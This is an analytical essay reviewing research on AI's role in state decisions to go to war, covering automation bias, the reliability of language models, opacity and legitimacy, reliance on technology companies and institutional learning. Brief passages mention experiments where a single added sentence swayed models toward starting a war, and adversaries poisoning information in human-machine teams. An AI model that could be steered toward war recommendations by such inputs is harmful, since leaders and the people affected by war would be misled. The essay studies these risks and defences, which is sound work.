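Lushenko concludes that officers do not defer to machines automatically. But he measured what they said about trust, and an officer who expresses scepticism in a survey may still accept an output when tired and short of time. Younger officers may also be less sceptical. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets training at American universities. Modern War Institute reports that the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept an inaccurate system, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission.

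Neither experiment tested a decision to start a war. Kahn and colleagues studied target identification, and Lushenko asked about a technology that the army was using in a large war already under way, although he argues that his results probably extend to strategic decisions. A cabinet has far longer than ten seconds to decide, which should help it resist bad advice, but ministers usually depend on others for their evidence, while the cadets could look at the aircraft for themselves. The experiments also did not measure deskilling, which would require following the same people for years.

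### Do language models "always make things up"?

Erskine and Miller worry that large language models will make deference worse, because people mistake them for something increasingly human. They argue that these models imitate deliberation and self-reflection but are capable of neither. They even think it is misleading to say that a model makes mistakes, because it is designed to predict which symbol is likely to come next and does so whether or not the result is true. They write that such models "always make things up" and that the output sometimes happens to match reality.

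That is hard to reconcile with how well the best models now do on problems with checkable answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics whose answers could not be guessed or looked up. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write programs, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. Without web access, it still solved 92%.

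A system that was right only by luck could not do this. A physicist can rely on a model's calculations without settling whether it understands physics. Erskine and Miller are correct that nothing in a language model guarantees the truth of its output, but we can infer little from this about how often the output will be false. Erskine plans to teach leaders that such outputs are "data-driven guesses", but staff who use a model every day and find it nearly always right will soon stop believing the warning.

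The complication still holds, because a good record on checkable problems can encourage trust in answers that nobody can check. Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known methods extend an existing result. They point out that physicists must first work out which questions are worth asking, and that calculations with verifiable answers come late. A government considering war has some checkable questions, such as how long an armoured division needs to reach the border. It also has to predict what an adversary will do and decide what would be worth the deaths. A model could be excellent at estimating travel times but poor at predicting the adversary, and its users would have learned to trust it from the travel estimates. Chupilkin's experiments give a reason for caution, since adding a single sentence greatly changed how likely models were to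 start a war.

Higher accuracy can also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. A more accurate system may still be worth having. If it is wrong once in 1,000 times and its users never notice, fewer errors get through than with a system that is wrong once in 20 times and whose users catch half. But users will almost never catch the rare error, and in a decision on war a single uncaught error could be disastrous.

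### Can AI strengthen human judgement?

Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who wrote for both special issues, thinks AI could improve the reasoning of the military commanders who advise political leaders. As Erskine and Miller summarise her argument, AI could narrow down and rank possible courses of action, help commanders picture how events might unfold, and offset human weaknesses such as emotional and physical fatigue.

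The point about fatigue is persuasive. Governments often make these decisions after nights without sleep, though exhausted advisers are also poor at catching a machine's errors. Ranking the options is more troublesome, because leaders may never consider an option that the system has dropped. Vold acknowledges such dangers in her brief for Erskine's report, where she warns that systems built to assist people can cause "moral and cognitive atrophy", and that those that monitor their users may become tools of surveillance and manipulation. She wants regulators to keep monitoring these systems after they are introduced, because people who depend on a tool may think less well if it changes or stops working.

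Some deskilling is a normal result of specialisation. People have always given up skills that others could exercise for them, and a president can do the job well without being able to interpret a satellite image. The danger comes when nobody keeps the skill, or when decision-makers do not consult those who have kept it.

Jenny Davis, a sociologist at Vanderbilt University, proposes "experts-in-the-loop" to address that danger. In her brief for Erskine's report, she says that people with deep knowledge of the subject, such as senior officers and intelligence specialists, should be core decision makers whenever AI contributes to a decision on war. She does not consider technicians who understand the software an adequate substitute. Davis would prohibit automated decisions to use force, give the experts basic technical training, and keep training and assessing them in their own fields.

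This proposal goes further than the pledges to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons, which do not specify what the human must know. It does not ensure that a leader will listen, and it depends on a supply of experts. Analysts acquire their judgement partly by doing routine work, which agencies will be most tempted to give to software.

Neil Renic, who studies the ethics of war, is much more pessimistic than Vold. He examines two principles from the just war tradition, the body of ethical thought on when war is justified. One requires a reasonable prospect of success, and the other concerns how likely the use of force is to escalate. Renic thinks optimism about using AI to apply these principles is largely misplaced, even though both involve probabilities and so seem better suited to machines than anything else in the tradition. He thinks leaders need a "tragic sensibility", an awareness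 that foresight is limited and uncertainty in war is permanent. In his brief for Erskine's report, he argues that the speed, inflexibility and false confidence of algorithmic advice dull this awareness and will probably lead to more imprudent and immoral uses of force.

Renic describes a tendency that nobody has yet measured in decisions on war. False confidence is also not unique to machines, and a system that clearly displayed its uncertainty might make a leader more hesitant than a confident general would. His practical advice is useful even to someone who doubts the prediction. He suggests virtual-reality exercises that speed up a simulated decision until the participants can no longer reason about it ethically or override the system. He also wants governments to leave some "slack" in the process, accepting some inefficiency so that people can improvise when events arise that the software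 can't handle. An intelligence agency could apply this by having its analysts write some assessments without AI, which would be slower but would help train the experts on whom Davis's proposal depends.

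## The third and fourth complications: opacity, legitimacy and the organisation of the state

Erskine and Miller's third complication is the opacity of AI systems. Analysts who keep their own skills can judge whether they agree with a system's forecast, but they usually can't explain how the system arrived at it, and often its developers can't either. The fourth complication concerns the state's institutions.

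### Why opacity might make a war illegitimate

The argument starts from the premise that a state that goes to war owes others a justification they can assess. Nearly every government accepts this, at least in public, and even Russia offered a justification for invading Ukraine. But machine-learning systems draw on statistical patterns spread across enormous numbers of internal values, and nobody may be able to say which patterns produced a particular output. If that output strongly influenced the decision to go to war, the government may be unable to explain the decision or even to understand it fully. Citizens and other states then cannot judge whether the war was justified, and may refuse to accept that it was.

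Erskine and Miller made roughly this argument in 2024. In 2026 they added that opacity could create a crisis of accountability if others condemn the war as illegal or unjust, because it may be impossible to establish who was at fault. They also added that a decision may seem partly beyond the state's control if it relies on systems from outside suppliers.

One of their examples is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Britain's official inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, concluded in 2016 that the government had not exhausted the peaceful options, that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat, and that ministers had presented the intelligence about Iraqi weapons with unjustified certainty. The inquiry could reach the last conclusion because it had the records to compare what intelligence officers had written with what ministers told the public.

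An AI system that left no readable record of its reasoning would make such an inquiry harder. But Iraq is poor evidence that opacity is what makes a war illegitimate, because the British government explained its decision at length in 2003, without AI obscuring it, and the explanation was bad.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Explaining how a government reached a decision is different from giving good reasons for it. Suppose a system warns that a neighbour will attack within days. Officials investigate, find troops at the border and full fuel trucks, and intercept an order to advance. They can show this evidence to other governments, and it is just as strong even if nobody learns how the system noticed the danger. If they find nothing, the system's opacity is a serious problem, because the forecast is the government's only justification.

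The second situation is quite likely to arise, because much of AI's appeal is that it finds patterns people miss, and warnings based on those patterns are harder for human analysts to check. US special forces tested a system called Raven Sentry in Afghanistan between 2019 and 2021. It learned how past insurgent attacks correlated with weather, news, social media posts and satellite images, and it reportedly predicted attacks with 70% accuracy. That is good enough for a commander deciding whether to double the guard, but a government could hardly tell the Security Council that a similar correlation proved an attack was imminent.

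Good reasons are also not enough for accountability, since a government might publish reasons that had nothing to do with its decision. An inquiry has to find out what ministers relied on to expose this, and secrecy already makes that difficult. A government can open its files later, as Britain did for the Chilcot inquiry, but a model may be as opaque in ten years as it is now.

Investigators would have one new advantage, because they could rerun the same system without a single piece of intelligence and see whether the warning disappeared. They cannot test a former prime minister's judgement in this way. This would work only if the government had kept the exact version of the system and its inputs, and if the supplier allowed the test.

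### Accountability without a full explanation

Several contributors doubt that explaining the algorithm is the right goal. Osonde Osoba, who compares military institutions with other complex systems that adapt to change, argues in his brief for Erskine's report that technical explanations will not solve the accountability problem. This is plausible, because a parliament could have a perfect account of a model's calculations and still not know who approved its use or why a minister trusted it. Osoba proposes a minimal set of governance standards, adapted from private companies, to build a culture of accountability in military organisations.

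Bianca Baggiarini of Deakin University wants governments to treat social and political transparency as at least as important as technical transparency. In practice, that might mean telling the public who argued for a war and what alternatives they considered. She is also more pessimistic than Osoba and, according to Erskine and Miller's summary of her 2024 article, doubts that AI-supported decisions on war are compatible with democratic legitimacy. That seems too sweeping if the AI only translates intercepted messages, but it is a reasonable worry if a cabinet treats a secret AI forecast as decisive.

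Sarah Logan of the Australian National University offers the most developed alternative. She observes that democracies hold leaders to account largely through documents, such as the minutes of meetings. Harry Truman's presidential library, for instance, holds more than 500 documents on the decision to bomb Hiroshima. AI leaves no equivalent record of how it reached an output, so Logan turns to international criminal law. According to Erskine and Miller, judges in that field can apportion accountability without internal records or certainty about what happened.

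Logan's main example is the tribunal the UN created in 1993 to try crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Its judges had to weigh DNA analysis and satellite images, although they were experts in neither. In the trial of Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general, forensic evidence from mass graves supported survivors' accounts of the executions. In another case, the defence called its own experts to challenge the DNA matching, and the judges said this testimony had only strengthened their confidence in the matching. She concludes that corroboration and open challenge can partly make up for not understanding a technology.

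The satellite images set a more awkward precedent. The United States supplied them on condition that nobody discuss in court how it had obtained them, and the judges admitted them over the defence's objections because they trusted the source. A government could ask for the same trust in its AI supplier, even when people wanted to examine that supplier's reliability.

The comparison with DNA is weaker still for forecasts. Laboratories can test DNA matching on samples whose origin they already know, and investigators could dig up the graves. If a state strikes first because a system predicted an attack, nobody can find out whether the attack would have come. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, say it is almost impossible to prove that a pre-emptive strike based on an AI's reading of troop movements was mistaken. Logan's approach may therefore be more useful before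 a war than after it. Requiring leaders to have independent evidence before they act on an AI warning would deal with most of the problem of justification, but it would not help in a crisis too short to gather that evidence.

### Dependence on technology companies

Hammond-Errey (2026), in *Architectures of AI*, sees a different threat to legitimacy in the ownership of the technology. She treats AI as an ecosystem of data, connectivity, energy, computing capacity and workers. According to Erskine and Miller, she argues that American companies hold such concentrated power over this ecosystem that they could undermine the autonomy of states that use AI in decisions on war. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center also describes national security as increasingly dependent on these firms' business decisions and ethical standards.

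Logan's brief for Erskine's report describes one way this dependence could distort a decision. Companies control most of the data used to build large language models and have little commercial reason to cooperate with intelligence agencies. An agency that buys a model therefore can't easily check what data the model was trained on, or whether someone tampered with it. Much of the data is English text from the internet, which is a poor guide to a government that conducts its politics in another language.

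Suppliers can influence some states more than others. American forces used Claude against Iran despite the dispute with Anthropic, but Australia has no comparable power over an American company. Hammond-Errey advises Australia to map its dependencies and to invest in its own public systems where it needs them. This dependence is not entirely new, since smaller allies already rely on American intelligence that they can't fully verify. But an ally can at least ask another government's analysts how they reached a conclusion.

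### From individuals to organisations

An organisation can make bad decisions even when everyone in it is competent. Political scientists call its recurring faults "pathologies". Erskine and Miller cite a 1999 article by Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore, who studied how the rules and culture of international organisations can lead them to defeat their own purposes. Even if nobody lies, a minister will receive a much more confident report than the analysts wrote if each office in an intelligence agency removes a caveat or two before passing it on.

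In 2024, Erskine and Miller predicted worse pathologies. The newer version lists these as only one possible effect, alongside stronger institutions and reforms that states might make to reduce the risks. It is easier to defend, mainly because it no longer makes a prediction that events could prove wrong.

The fourth complication differs from individual automation bias, in which a person could check an output but doesn't. If an agency cuts the time for checking from two days to one hour because its system is usually right, even its most sceptical analyst won't have time to catch every error.

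### Could a state lose its ability to learn?

Erskine and Jenny Davis, the sociologist who proposed experts-in-the-loop, worry about AI systems that become part of a state's ordinary procedures. They call this "Borgs in the org", after the part-human, part-machine species in *Star Trek*. They fear that these systems will damage institutional learning, in which a state reviews what it did and changes its rules or structures in ways that outlast the people involved. Their example of such learning is Britain after the Chilcot report, when the government examined how advice reached ministers and how to revise a strategy that was going wrong.

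The four changes that Erskine and Davis predict in their brief for Erskine's report include new systems sending information along routes that bypass parts of the chain of command and the reviews that went with them. Erskine and Davis accept that this disruption may be temporary, since a government can redraw its lines of accountability.

Some steps in the decision will also become impossible to audit. An inquiry might find that a system had rated an attack 85% likely but be unable to establish why, and so not know what to correct. It could still recommend that ministers demand independent evidence next time.

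The third change is that deference to machines will become official procedure, as in the agency that cut its checking time. Once people see the remaining checks as redundant, the agency may abolish them. This could happen without anyone deciding that the system should have the final word, and it would be hard to reverse once the people who did the checking had left.

Finally, machine learning may tie a state's plans to the past, because it interprets the present through old data. This is too strong as a general claim, since GPT-6 Astra also learned from existing material and solved physics problems that nobody had published. The worry is more convincing when the question is whether a government will break with its own history. A system trained on Soviet conduct up to 1985 would probably not have predicted that Mikhail Gorbachev would let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, although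 few human experts predicted it either.

Erskine and Davis argue that a state that learns less will respond less to criticism from abroad, and so become less likely to respect the norms that restrain war. If many states learned less, the norms themselves could decay. Erskine and Davis claim only that a state must be able to learn to absorb a norm, not that learning makes it accept one. A government that had stopped learning might still obey a norm for fear of sanctions.

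This argument is theoretical. The Chilcot inquiry was a real attempt by a state to learn from a war, but it involved no AI, and Erskine and Davis offer no case in which AI prevented a state from learning.

### Eighteen agencies and one president

The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which spend more than $100 billion a year and often treat one another as rivals. Erskine and Miller think different agencies, and even groups within them, will probably use their own AI systems. A president considering nuclear weapons could receive conflicting assessments from several of these systems. Officials might combine the assessments into one recommendation, but it could contain little more than the points on which the systems agreed.

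The clash between the agencies' AI systems is a prediction based on their observed rivalry. Some conflict might be useful, because it would show the president that the answer was uncertain. In an October 2002 estimate, most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed and set out its reasons in the same document, so readers could weigh them. If two opaque systems disagree and nobody can explain why, a president has little basis for choosing between them other than his own preference.

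### What organisations could gain

Osoba thinks that a team of people and machines has a "cognitive diversity" that could make its decisions more efficient. This benefit depends on the people still thinking for themselves, because they add no diversity if they always accept the machine's answer. Osoba also warns that an adversary could exploit the mixture to poison the information flowing through the team. He recommends regular red-team exercises, in which a friendly group attacks the organisation to find its weaknesses.

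Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general, expects AI to help armed forces learn faster, which seems to contradict Erskine and Davis. He wants algorithms to support adaptation at every level, from individual soldiers to institutions, and to connect battlefield lessons with strategy. But he thinks success will depend almost entirely on people, culture and procedures, and he insists that armed forces first decide how to measure effectiveness.

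That condition largely explains the disagreement. An army can count how many drones a new tactic brings down and improve the tactic within weeks, but no similar measure shows whether a government should have gone to war. AI could therefore make a state much better at fighting without helping it learn when to avoid war.

### Who fits AI into the state

Much may depend on integrators, Müller and colleagues' term for the specialists who fit an AI system into an organisation. Few leaders have heard of these specialists, who mediate between the system's developers, who often know little about politics or war, and its users, who often know little about AI. When something fails, people tend to blame the developers or the users and overlook the integrators.

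Müller and colleagues take their historical evidence from older technologies, including naval aircraft and codes. An aircraft first took off from a stationary ship in 1910, but no pilot landed on a moving one until 1917, and aircraft carriers also needed inventions such as gear to stop an aircraft on a short deck. In 1942 the Japanese navy kept reusing the same codewords for places, which helped American codebreakers work out that it planned to attack Midway. These cases show that a technology can fail because of how an organisation uses it. They are a less helpful guide to AI advice on war, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge, because a government may never know whether the advice to go to war was right, whereas a navy knows whether an aircraft has landed safely.

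Integrators may also lack the power to object, because a politician can overrule or dismiss a contractor who says that a system isn't ready. Ordinary testing is also difficult, since a system for heads of government has only a handful of users, who change with each administration. Müller and colleagues recommend compulsory training for integrators, minimum standards for their responsibilities, organised discussions with users and plans for shutting a system down in an emergency.

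Mitja Sienknecht examines "responsibility gaps", which arise when no human is clearly responsible for a decision that a machine made or influenced. She proposes that designated people take "proxy responsibility" for such decisions. An AI oversight body would make this possible by bringing together experts in law, ethics and technology with decision-makers and members of civil society. It would sit within the military and advise on decisions to use force.

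Erskine insists that responsibility stays with political and military leaders. This leaves less room for a gap in responsibility, and it seems right whenever a leader has made the final decision. Sienknecht's proposal is more useful for automated self-defence, where nobody may have chosen the particular response. Her oversight body would also need protection from leaders looking for someone to blame, because it could advise against a war but not stop one.

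Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo thinks that improving AI models should not overshadow educating the people who use them. He recommends training analysts in "futures literacy", to help them cope with uncertainty, and giving part of the government the job of challenging AI-assisted intelligence. He wants officials to practise this questioning in normal times so that it is routine before a crisis. This is the most direct answer to Erskine and Davis's fear that officials will defer to AI, provided that the challengers have enough time and senior officials listen to them.

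Such reviews take time. Osoba describes a hypothetical state whose procedures for governing AI delay its decisions on how to respond so much that they weaken deterrence. A state that expects missile attacks would therefore have to do most of its reviews before it installs a system. Delay is much less dangerous for a government considering a war of choice. Since Iraq posed no imminent threat in March 2003, Britain could have spent several more weeks questioning its intelligence without leaving itself open to attack.
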